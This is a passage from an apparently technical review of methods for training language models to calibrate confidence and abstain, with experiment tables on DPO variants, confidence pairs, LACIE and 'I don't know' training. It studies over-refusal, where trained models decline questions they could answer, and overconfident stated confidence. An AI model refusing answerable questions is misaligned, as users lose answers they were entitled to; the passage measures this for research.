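The loss is still linear in c, so it pushes confidence to an extreme. A pull towards the surrogate would instead cap confidence at 73%. With two possible tokens, one of which is correct 70% of the time, the average loss is still lowest when the model gives that token 100%. The surrogate's narrow range only weakens the push towards extreme confidence. With the surrogate held fixed, the slope of the loss is $1-2\tilde z$, which never exceeds 0.46 in size, compared with 1 for the true outcome. The calibration loss also has a weight of only 0.1 in the total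 loss.

The experiments nevertheless show lower calibration error. Parikh and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on five multiple-choice and classification datasets. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, wrote the training responses, and an answer key determined which were chosen and which were rejected. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The last baseline adds a cross-entropy loss to DPO, which does pull confidence towards the surrogate.

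| Dataset | SFT | DPO | RCFT | DPO + cross-entropy | DPO + CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| SNLI | 25.2 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| ANLI | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| TL;DR | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 23.3 |

CATTO's ECE is 2.2 to 7.6 points lower than plain DPO's, but only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than that of the best other DPO-based method. Results varied enough between runs that the smaller differences, of 0.2 to 1.2 points, could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out label smoothing, a form of SFT with softened targets, whose ECE was much lower than CATTO's on ANLI (15.8) but far higher on CommonsenseQA (42.2).

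If the loss does not reward calibration, something else must explain the improvement over DPO, possibly the smaller amount of training. The DPO runs lasted six epochs, while the CATTO runs lasted two and used only 500 preference pairs. Because repeated DPO can inflate confidence, a shorter run on fewer pairs might have lowered the ECE without any new loss. The cross-entropy baseline supports this explanation, since it also used 500 pairs and beat plain DPO on every dataset, even though its calibration loss was quite different. Running plain DPO for two epochs on the same 500 pairs would show whether the amount of training explains the improvement.

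The treatment of rejected responses may also matter. For these, the calibration loss uses $1-\tilde z$ as its target, so it lowers the model's confidence when the model confidently predicts the next word. Most words in a wrong answer are ordinary ones that any good model predicts easily, so this probably lowers confidence in general and partly cancels the increase from the chosen responses.

On SNLI, where the improvement was largest, accuracy also rose by 3.2 points. In an overconfident model, higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

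Most of the miscalibration in this experiment was present before DPO. The SFT model already had an ECE of 22 to 28 points, and DPO changed it by at most 2.3 points. The test format probably contributed, because the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, and confidence is measured as the probability of that label. Once the written reasoning ends in answer B, the model gives B a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

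The comparison with temperature scaling is not a fair test either. Parikh and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the SFT model, and they sampled the answers at the fitted temperature. This changed the answers as well as the confidence, whereas ordinary temperature scaling changes only the confidence.

In a second experiment, the models were trained on MMLU and tested on the five other datasets. CATTO had the lowest ECE of the DPO-based methods on all five, between 1.5 and 10.4 points below DPO. But these models did poorly on the tasks. CATTO's accuracy was below chance on both RewardBench 2 (16.8% with four options) and TL;DR (29.6% with two).

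The best evidence for CATTO comes from a test in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest label confidence.

| Dataset | DPO, one answer | DPO, best of eight | CATTO, one answer | CATTO, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 64.1% | 72.2% |
| SNLI | 75.4% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| ANLI | 72.0% | 68.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
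| TL;DR | 63.9% | 62.4% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 67.5% | 73.1% | 74.3% |

Choosing the answer with the highest confidence helped the CATTO model on every dataset but did not help the DPO model on any. CATTO seems to improve how confidence ranks competing answers to the same question. A uniform drop in confidence could not produce this result, because the same answer would still rank highest. Abstention depends on how confidence ranks answers across different questions, which this test does not measure.

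CATTO trains faster than RCFT. On one A100 processor, its two epochs took 76 to 135 minutes, compared with 70 to 78 minutes for six epochs of DPO and 24 to 48 hours for RCFT. RCFT should be faster in its original form, where the training answers are single letters instead of written reasoning.

### Putting a ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not depend on an answer key. DPO rewards every further increase in the margin m, so they stop the reward at a ceiling:

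$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta m,\,M_{\max})\bigr),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\log|V|}$$

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the first token of the response, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Dividing by log|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, scales it to between 0 and 1. The ceiling is meant to allow less separation when the reference model is less certain. With the main settings, $M_0$ = 3.8 and γ = 1, it is 3.8 when the model is certain and 1.4 when the model gives every token equal probability.

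When a pair's margin is below the ceiling, the loss is the same as DPO's. Above it, the loss is constant, so the gradient is zero and the pair no longer contributes to training. This restricts the margin less than IPO does, because IPO pulls an excessive margin back to its target, while here updates from other pairs can still widen the margin.

The ceiling applies to βm, so with β = 0.1 it allows m to reach 38. If a question has two one-word answers that start out equally likely, a margin of only 11 means 99.998% confidence. The ceiling therefore does not directly stop a model from becoming certain of a short answer, and works more like early stopping for each pair. By the time βm reaches the ceiling of 3.8, DPO's gradient on the margin has fallen to about 4% of its initial strength, so removing the remainder should matter mainly over many epochs.

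In the experiments, one epoch of training with the ceiling on four starting models removed 148 confident errors (wrong answers with at least 95% confidence) across about 89,000 answers. The table shows the longer run on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 22,267 test questions.

| Epoch | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | ECE, with ceiling | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
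| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.279 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.291 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 0.298 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.332 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.363 | 47.6% |

After eight epochs, the ceiling cut confident errors by 35.3% compared with DPO and prevented DPO's fall in accuracy to 43.8%. But DPO is overtrained by then. Stopping ordinary DPO after one epoch would give the same accuracy as eight epochs with the ceiling, and 1,630 confident errors, only 71 more. The ceiling is most useful when a developer needs long training for other reasons or can't tell when to stop.

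ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten epochs. Accuracy stayed flat and confident errors fell, so the increase probably comes from answers below the 95% threshold, which the error count excludes. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues elsewhere report an ECE of about 0.36 after one epoch with the ceiling. If that figure is right, ECE hardly changed.

The entropy adjustment may be unnecessary. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before any training, 153 after one epoch of DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the adjusted one. The difference of four errors between the two ceilings is too small to show that the adjustment helps.

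### Weighting uncertain pairs

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) changes how much DPO learns from each preference pair. It splits a response into claims, builds a graph of which claims support which, and uses the graph to score the response for factual accuracy, sound structure and uncertainty. The scores adjust the margin, and pairs with high uncertainty count for less in training.

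The average ECE was 0.112 for SFT, 0.101 for DPO and 0.087 for TUR-DPO, and the Brier scores were 0.211, 0.198 and 0.189. TUR-DPO improved most on DPO for answers with more than 90% confidence, where the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 9.2 points to 6.4. However, Abas and colleagues calculated these figures from the probabilities a separate verifier assigned to the claims and from an AI judge's confidence, so the figures show little about the model's token confidence. This may be why DPO appears better calibrated than SFT here, in contrast to Huang and colleagues' findings on factual questions.

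### Answer keys and abstention

Temperature scaling, CFT and RCFT all need questions with known answers. CATTO does too, because its loss treats the tokens of a chosen response as correct, which makes sense only if the chosen response is right. TUR-DPO uses measures such as exact match with a reference answer where they exist, and can otherwise use an AI judge. Only the margin ceiling works with ordinary preference pairs, including pairs from open-ended chats. But it applies equally to true and false answers, so the loss doesn't train the model to tell them apart.

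Even so, Huang and colleagues report that the ceiling improved the ranking. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the AUROC of token confidence was 0.714 with the ceiling, 0.564 for DPO, and 0.612 for the model before preference training. It is unclear why a limit on training would make the ranking better than it was before that training.

They ran the only direct test of abstention with any of these new objectives. A filter withheld uncertain answers while keeping at least 97% of the correct ones. It removed 21 more errors than correct answers before DPO, 8 more after DPO, and 54 more after DPO with the ceiling. The filter was separate from the model, so the test does not show whether the model itself would decline more of the questions it gets wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how well confidence ranks answers, so their results do not show whether CFT's lower ECE would help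 a filter choose better than temperature scaling does.

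## Can preference pairs teach a model to state its confidence?

A chatbot's users usually see only its text, so better-calibrated token probabilities help them only if the text changes too. Preference pairs can train that text directly. Both responses in a pair can give the same answer while expressing different levels of confidence, and the developer marks the response with the more suitable level as chosen.

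Researchers disagree about which level of stated confidence a preference pair should favor. They have tried to make stated confidence match the correctness of the answer, the model's token confidence, or whether a listener should accept the answer. The table shows an invented pair for each target. In all three, the model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with a token confidence of 62%.

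| Target | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Sydney. Confidence: 2 out of 10 | Sydney. Confidence: 9 out of 10 |
| Token confidence | Sydney. Probability: 62% | Sydney. Probability: 90% |
| Listener's decision | I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure. | It's Sydney. I remember it well from school. |

If the token confidence were 97%, the second method would raise the stated confidence in this wrong answer, while the other two would still lower it.

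### Matching correctness

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, measured reward models' bias towards high stated confidence on about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for these models. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When the reward model ArmoRM compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, it preferred the high-confidence copy 97% of the time for good responses and 87% for bad ones. ArmoRM picked the better response in 92% of pairs without confidence scores, but in only 41% when the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score.

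The team also tested a DPO-trained model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, using its log-probability ratio to the reference model as the reward. This reward favored the high confidence score in about 60% of cases, a much weaker bias. But the model's stated confidence on a multiple-choice test was mostly near the top of the scale, while the SFT model it was trained from gave a wider range.

To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 public preference datasets and made two copies of every response, one with a high score and one with a low score. For a response that had won its original comparison, the high-score copy became the chosen one. For a response that had lost, the low-score copy did. They then trained two finished DPO models for one more epoch with the loss

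$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)-w\bigl[\log\sigma(\beta m_{\text{win}})+\log\sigma(\beta m_{\text{lose}})\bigr]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the original pair. In the second term, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the margin of the high score over the low one after the winning response, and $m_{\text{lose}}$ is the margin of the low score over the high one after the losing response. The two copies compared in each margin contain the same answer, so the answer's probability cancels and only the score's probability remains.

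This loss teaches the model to choose between high and low confidence scores, but not which score to give within each range. Because the scores are random within each range, a 7 is as good as a 10 after a winning response, and the pairs never contain a 4, 5 or 6. The loss's optimum is also too extreme. If responses of a certain kind win 60% of their comparisons, DPO's optimal margin is (1/β) log(0.6/0.4). With the β of 0.01 used here, that multiplies the odds of a high score over a low one by about 4 × 10¹⁷. A model trained to the optimum would therefore give a high score whenever a response was more likely to win than to lose. A short training run stops far from this point, which probably helps calibration.

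Leng and colleagues did not check whether the answers in the pairs were correct. They treated a response as good if it won its comparison, but both responses in a pair may be right or both wrong. Where the dataset provided ratings, they reduced this problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality.

The table averages the published results across six tests for models that reasoned before answering. The middle column shows a control trained on the same original pairs with ordinary DPO and no confidence scores.

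| Model and measure | Original DPO model | More ordinary DPO | With confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ECE | 0.329 | 0.241 | 0.184 |
| Mistral-7B, AUROC | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B, accuracy | 63.9% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, ECE | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.258 |
| Llama3-8B, AUROC | 0.577 | 0.580 | 0.628 |
| Llama3-8B, accuracy | 60.6% | 59.9% | 58.8% |

The confidence pairs improved calibration and ranking in both models. For Mistral, however, more than half of the fall in ECE also appeared in the control, so that part came from further training on these datasets, not from the confidence scores. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the control was better calibrated than the model trained on confidence pairs (0.021 against 0.055).

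Calibration error remains large on hard questions. When Mistral had to answer school maths problems without reasoning, it got about 8% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.87 to 0.68, which implies that its average stated confidence fell from about 96% to about 75%.

In separate RLHF experiments, Leng and colleagues used confidence pairs to retrain the reward model before running PPO. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered average ECE from 0.337 to 0.272 for Mistral-7B and from 0.298 to 0.256 for Llama3-8B. These reductions are smaller than those for the DPO models, but the two sets of runs started from different models and used different training data.

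Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, built preference pairs by fact-checking a model's answers. The model answers a question as a list of separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the claims against retrieved evidence, and a larger model then rewrites the confidence values and the reasoning behind them. Supported claims get more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones nearly 0. The corrected version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one, and both contain the same claims.

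Liu and Wang chose DPO for this stage over reinforcement learning with a calibration reward. When a model samples several long answers to one question, the answers make different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect those claims rather than the confidence values. Creating each preference pair by editing a single answer removes this noise.

DPO was the third of four training stages. The table shows the results after each stage on biographies and on FactBench, a set of varied factual requests.

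| Stage | FactBench ECE | FactBench AUROC | Biography ECE | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.162 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| SFT | 0.137 | 0.563 | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Reinforcement learning for format and relevance | 0.157 | 0.605 | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| DPO on confidence | 0.159 | 0.648 | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.189 | 0.676 |

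The DPO stage improved AUROC on both tests. It more than halved the ECE on biographies but left it almost unchanged on FactBench. The drop on biographies mainly reversed an increase from the first two stages, since the original model was better calibrated than the final one. The share of correct claims also rose from 49.2% to 64.7% during the DPO stage, which could account for over half of the drop.

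A model must also write its confidence in a readable format before preference pairs can correct that confidence. *LoVeC* (2025), which applies DPO and ORPO to stated confidence in long answers, reports that models often ignored the requested format. Its training therefore begins with an epoch of SFT on the chosen responses.

### Matching token confidence

A developer can also build confidence pairs without an answer key or human preferences. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and recorded both the stated percentage and the token confidence in the letter the model picked. They used the original response as the rejected one and a copy with the percentage replaced by the token confidence as the chosen one. They aimed to make the two signals consistent, whether or not either matched accuracy.

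They trained adapters for three models on 9,348 pairs, using the IPO loss to limit overfitting. The table shows averages over four tests, two of which used datasets not in the training data. The gap is the average difference between stated and token confidence.

| Model | Gap, in points | Rank correlation of the two signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 → 5.0 | 0.34 → 0.42 | 74.4% → 74.8% |
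| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 → 44.0 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 45.8% → 56.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 → 48.9 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 52.1% → 45.5% |

The method worked only for Gemma, whose stated confidence and token confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100% and changed little during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from a collapse towards high values, which would shrink the gap between the two without making either more informative.

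After training, Mistral stated 40% to 50% confidence on most questions, and Llama's stated confidence shifted to the lower half of the scale, while both models' token confidence rose. The targets in the pairs came from the models before training, so they no longer described the trained models.

Training can move probability to numbers that appear in neither response of a pair, which may explain why Mistral settled on values that matched neither signal. Suppose a model states 95% confidence 90% of the time, 62% confidence 0.1% of the time, and other numbers the rest of the time. If training raises the raw score of the chosen "62" by 3 and lowers that of the rejected "95" by 3, the model will state 62% confidence 12% of the time, 95% confidence 27% of the time, and other numbers 60% of the time. Real pairs probably make this worse, because the rejected numbers are often the same few high values,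 while the chosen numbers vary from question to question.

Even if a model's stated confidence perfectly matched its token confidence, the model could still be poorly calibrated. For example, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 75% and an average token confidence of 95%. Training its stated confidence to match its token confidence would increase its average overconfidence from 15 to 35 percentage points. Preference training makes this more likely because DPO itself can push token probabilities too high, as *Know When You're Wrong* argues.

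Training a model to match its stated confidence to its token confidence could still improve how well the stated confidence ranks answers. On multiple-choice questions, token confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, and a model that reported its token confidence faithfully would separate them equally well. A developer could first correct the token confidence with temperature scaling and then use the corrected values in the pairs, although this requires some questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest combining their method with calibration against correct answers.

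The experiments did not measure whether stated confidence matched accuracy. Mistral's stated confidence may have moved closer to its accuracy, since the model was right 45.5% of the time and mostly stated 40% to 50% confidence. But nearly constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Matching a listener's decision

People also judge confidence from tone and detail. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) was an early attempt to train a model's use of these cues, with one Mistral-7B model as a speaker and another as a listener. The speaker wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A program removed the answer from each response so that the listener had to rely on the wording. The listener then accepted or rejected the response, under instructions to act as if it knew nothing about the world.

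The team ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

1. The listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a correct answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The first line covers two equally good outcomes. A confident correct answer therefore ranks above a hesitant correct one, and a hesitant wrong answer ranks above a confident wrong one. The final dataset had 13,785 DPO pairs, balanced across five kinds of comparison.

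Unlike the pairs for the other two targets, these often contain two different answers, so training on them also rewards correctness. To isolate that effect, the team trained a control model on pairs that ranked correct answers above wrong ones without using the listener. The table shows how well the listener's probability of acceptance separated correct from wrong answers on 1,000 new trivia questions, and how often the speaker abstained.

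| Base model | AUROC, before | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, LACIE | Abstained, before | Abstained, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 12.9% | 32.8% |

The improvement over the control suggests that the listener's judgements added useful training signal beyond correctness. But the same listener model produced both the training labels and the test scores, so the speaker could have learned cues that work only on that model.

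A test with people makes this less likely. Five annotators judged Mistral's answers to 100 trivia questions, half of which the original model had answered wrongly. The team excluded answers to questions the annotators already knew.

| Outcome | Original Mistral-7B | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 31 | 30 |
| Accepted, wrong | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected, correct | 6 | 7 |
| Rejected, wrong | 10 | 24 |

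People accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% after it, while their acceptance of correct answers barely changed. The sample is small and covers one model and one type of question, but acceptance of wrong answers fell by too much for chance to be a likely explanation.

The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and often added details when it was right. Its answers could also be rude. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for answering "December" with 100% confidence.

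Abstention increased as a side effect, since none of the training responses was an abstention. A likely reason is that hedged answers and abstentions share phrases such as "I'm not sure", so making hedged answers more likely also makes abstentions more likely.

The abstentions were better than random but far from accurate. The original model was right on 33% of the questions where the trained Mistral abstained, compared with 62% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model gave about 100 fewer right answers and 145 fewer wrong ones. One of the lost right answers was "Upside Down", the number-one single on Diana Ross's album *Diana*.

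LACIE also raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 27% to 55%. The correctness-only control reached 39%. LACIE's share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%, partly because abstentions count as uninformative.

### What the model learns

A model can learn to state suitable confidence in several ways. For example, it might learn that it is weak at medicine, or learn to report how firmly it favours one answer over the others. These strategies give similar results on many questions but differ on those where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

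Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated them by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

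H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

After training, predicted accuracy correlated with true accuracy at an average of 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. But on the science and medicine topics, which differed most from the training topics, predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing.

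The result was reversed on arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. The same model's predictions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science and medicine, their predictions again tracked consistency more closely. Across individual questions, predictions also tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

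Yax and colleagues trained the models by regression, with an added output that predicts accuracy before the model answers. They did not use preference pairs or train the models to write a confidence score, so the result may not carry over fully to DPO. If it does, pairs based on correctness would teach a model about its weak areas only for questions similar to those in training. On unfamiliar topics, its stated confidence would mostly reflect how concentrated its token probabilities are, much like the signal Zhang and colleagues used as their target. Confident errors would then remain hard to detect even with perfectly labelled pairs.

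In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence, and found that the training mainly sharpened a confidence signal already present in the model's internal activations.

Learning to state its confidence is harder for a model that almost never writes low numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

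This is a problem for reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value i, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient on the raw score of value i is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

If the model states 30% confidence only once in a thousand responses, the gradient is multiplied by 0.001, even if 30% is the best value. Training then mostly moves probability among the high numbers the model already uses. In one reported run, a calibration reward lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC.

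Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole scale in an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a question the model solves 40% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They include equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. With one reinforcement learning method, adding the SFT stage lowered the final ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points on maths and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general reasoning.

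DPO on edited pairs avoids this problem. If the two responses differ only in the confidence value, the gradient that raises the raw score of the chosen value is βσ(−βm), with no factor for how often the model states that value. A pair can therefore teach a model to state 30% even if the model has never done so. This advantage disappears if a developer makes pairs only from the model's own samples, because low values would then rarely appear in the data.

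Even with a strong gradient, the model may not start using a rare confidence value, because DPO can leave the old value more likely if the reference model strongly favoured it. An SFT stage that spreads stated confidence across the scale could reduce this imbalance before DPO, but Wang and colleagues tested their version only with reinforcement learning.

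## Can preference pairs teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Preference pairs can teach abstention directly if "I don't know" is one of the two responses. In LACIE, abstentions rose only as a side effect of training a model to hedge. The difficulty is deciding which questions should have an abstention as the chosen response. Every question considered here has a correct answer, so the choice depends on what a particular model knows, which the developer has to estimate before building the pairs.

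### Building the pairs

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set out a recipe that later studies have reused with small changes:

1. Ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. Compare the responses with an answer key and calculate the share that are right.
3. Label the question "known" if that share reaches a threshold and "unknown" if it does not.
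4. For a known question, make a correct response the chosen one and "I don't know" the rejected one. For an unknown question, make "I don't know" the chosen response and one of the model's wrong answers the rejected one.

Suppose a model is asked ten times which river flows through Vienna, and it answers "the Danube" seven times and "the Rhine" three times. The label depends entirely on the threshold. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) follows a different rule, shown in the last row of the table. It uses abstentions only for questions the model always or never gets right.

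| Rule | Label | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | Known | The Danube | I don't know |
| Threshold 1.0 | Unknown | I don't know | The Rhine |
| Three-way rule | In between | The Danube | The Rhine |

Choosing a threshold amounts to choosing a penalty for wrong answers. Under the break-even rule given earlier, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of one point per wrong answer, and no finite penalty justifies a threshold of 1.0. For the Danube question, abstaining is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2.3 points.

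The pair in the second row correctly ranks "I don't know" above "the Rhine". But training on it also lowers the probability of the correct answer, the Danube, which appears in neither response. Suppose the model gives the Danube 70%, the Rhine 28% and "I don't know" 2%. If training raises the raw score of "I don't know" by 4 and lowers the Rhine's by 4, the Danube falls to 39% and "I don't know" rises to 61%.

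Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. A model that is right 95% of the time on a question gets all ten samples right only 60% of the time, so a threshold of 1.0 labels the question unknown 40% of the time.

For known questions, Cheng and colleagues took the chosen response from the model's own samples instead of the answer key, which avoids training the model to state facts it can't recall. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tested that idea with SFT by removing claims from the training responses if the base model, Qwen3-4B, could not recall them consistently. The resulting model declined 252 of 500 requests for a biography, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and the share of its claims that were supported rose from 36% to 56%. But the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Some of the extra refusals may come from the rewriting step, which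 could insert a refusal into the training data when too little of a response was left.

### Six methods on trivia questions

Cheng and colleagues used the recipe to compare six ways of getting Llama-2-7b-chat to abstain. They used 87,622 TriviaQA questions for training and validation and 11,313 for testing. With a threshold of 1.0, 45.05% of the test questions counted as known and the rest as unknown.

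- **Prompting** told the untrained model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.
- **SFT** trained it to give its own correct answer to known questions and a fixed abstention sentence to unknown ones.
- **DPO** started from a model that had received SFT on half of the data. The pairs came from that model's responses to the other half.
- **Best-of-ten** trained a reward model on the same kind of pairs, sampled ten responses from the SFT model for each test question, and kept the one with the highest score.
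- **PPO** trained the SFT model against that reward model.
- **Relabelling** combined the SFT datasets for ten thresholds and put a confidence level in each prompt, so that a user could later make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

They sorted the results into four "knowledge quadrants": right answers, abstentions on unknown questions, abstentions on known questions, and wrong answers. They call the sum of the first two the truthful rate. The table gives percentages of all test questions, with the other two quadrants combined in the last column.

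| Method | Right answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Truthful rate | Wrong answers and abstentions on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 25.2 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 21.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.5 |
| Relabelling | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 24.1 |

DPO did better than prompting in both desirable quadrants. Best-of-ten had the highest truthful rate, but it needs ten responses and ten reward scores for every user question.

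### Why SFT abstains too often

The SFT model answered only 6.0% of all questions incorrectly, but it abstained on 43% of the known questions, or 19.2% of all questions.

One likely reason is that more than half of the training examples probably ended in the same abstention sentence, while each of the others had its own answer. If the model can't tell whether a question is known, the SFT loss is lowest when the probability of abstaining matches the share of similar questions labelled unknown. Cheng and colleagues then had the model write the most likely token at every step, so if 55% of a group of similar questions are labelled unknown, the model will abstain on all of them, including the 45% it knows.

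Unlike SFT, DPO also shows the model that abstaining on a known question is a mistake, because "I don't know" is the rejected response for every known question. The DPO model gave 107 more right answers per 1,000 questions than the SFT model and abstained on 76 fewer unknown questions.

Xu and colleagues found more extreme over-refusal when they trained Llama 2 on arithmetic with SFT and tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The share of problems it answered fell from 46% to 20%, but its accuracy on the problems it answered rose only from 22.6% to 23.2%, so the extra abstentions were little better than random at screening out problems it would get wrong.

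DPO's gain over SFT may come mostly from abstaining less often, and only partly from choosing better when to abstain. The published figures do not separate DPO's wrong answers from its over-refusals, so the split has to be estimated. If both models are right on every known question they answer, and equally accurate on the unknown ones they answer, DPO's wrong answers would be about 11% of all questions, compared with SFT's 6%, and DPO's abstentions on known questions would also be about 11%. By this rough estimate, the SFT model abstained on 84% of unknown questions and 43% of known ones, a gap of 41 points, while the DPO model abstained on 70% and 24%, a gap of 46 points.

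Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a measure for this distinction. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. To estimate it, they let the model abstain in a first run and then make it answer the questions it had declined. When they used prompts to make five models more or less cautious, the abstention rate changed greatly, but the index changed by only 7% on average. Changes for individual models ranged from a 19% fall to a 42% rise. Still, it is much easier to change how often a model abstains than how well it chooses which questions to decline, so an experiment needs to report both.

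### The added SFT term

Cheng and colleagues found that plain DPO sometimes left the model unable to write the abstention sentence properly. They therefore added a small SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

The table shows the truthful rate for different values of α.

| Threshold | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
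|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| 1.0 | 66.1 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 75.7 |

With a threshold of 1.0, DPO without the SFT term did slightly worse than prompting. Adding a small SFT term raised the truthful rate by nearly 12 points. With a threshold of 0.5, the model readily wrote the sentence without the SFT term, and adding the term lowered the truthful rate by about 2 points.

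Likelihood displacement helps explain the problem, because DPO can make the abstention sentence less likely even on unknown questions, where it is the chosen response. The same sentence is the rejected response for known questions, and those pairs push down the probability of every word in it. The SFT term directly raises the probability of the exact wording. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025), which trains models that answer from retrieved documents to abstain, similarly adds an SFT term because DPO mainly lowered the probability of the rejected response instead of raising that of the chosen one.

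Some of the 12-point gain may be an artefact of scoring. The test counted a response as an abstention only if it contained the fixed sentence, so a reworded "I don't know" could count as a wrong answer. The DPO model occasionally reworded the sentence on another dataset, where the team searched for only part of it.

### What the truthful rate hides

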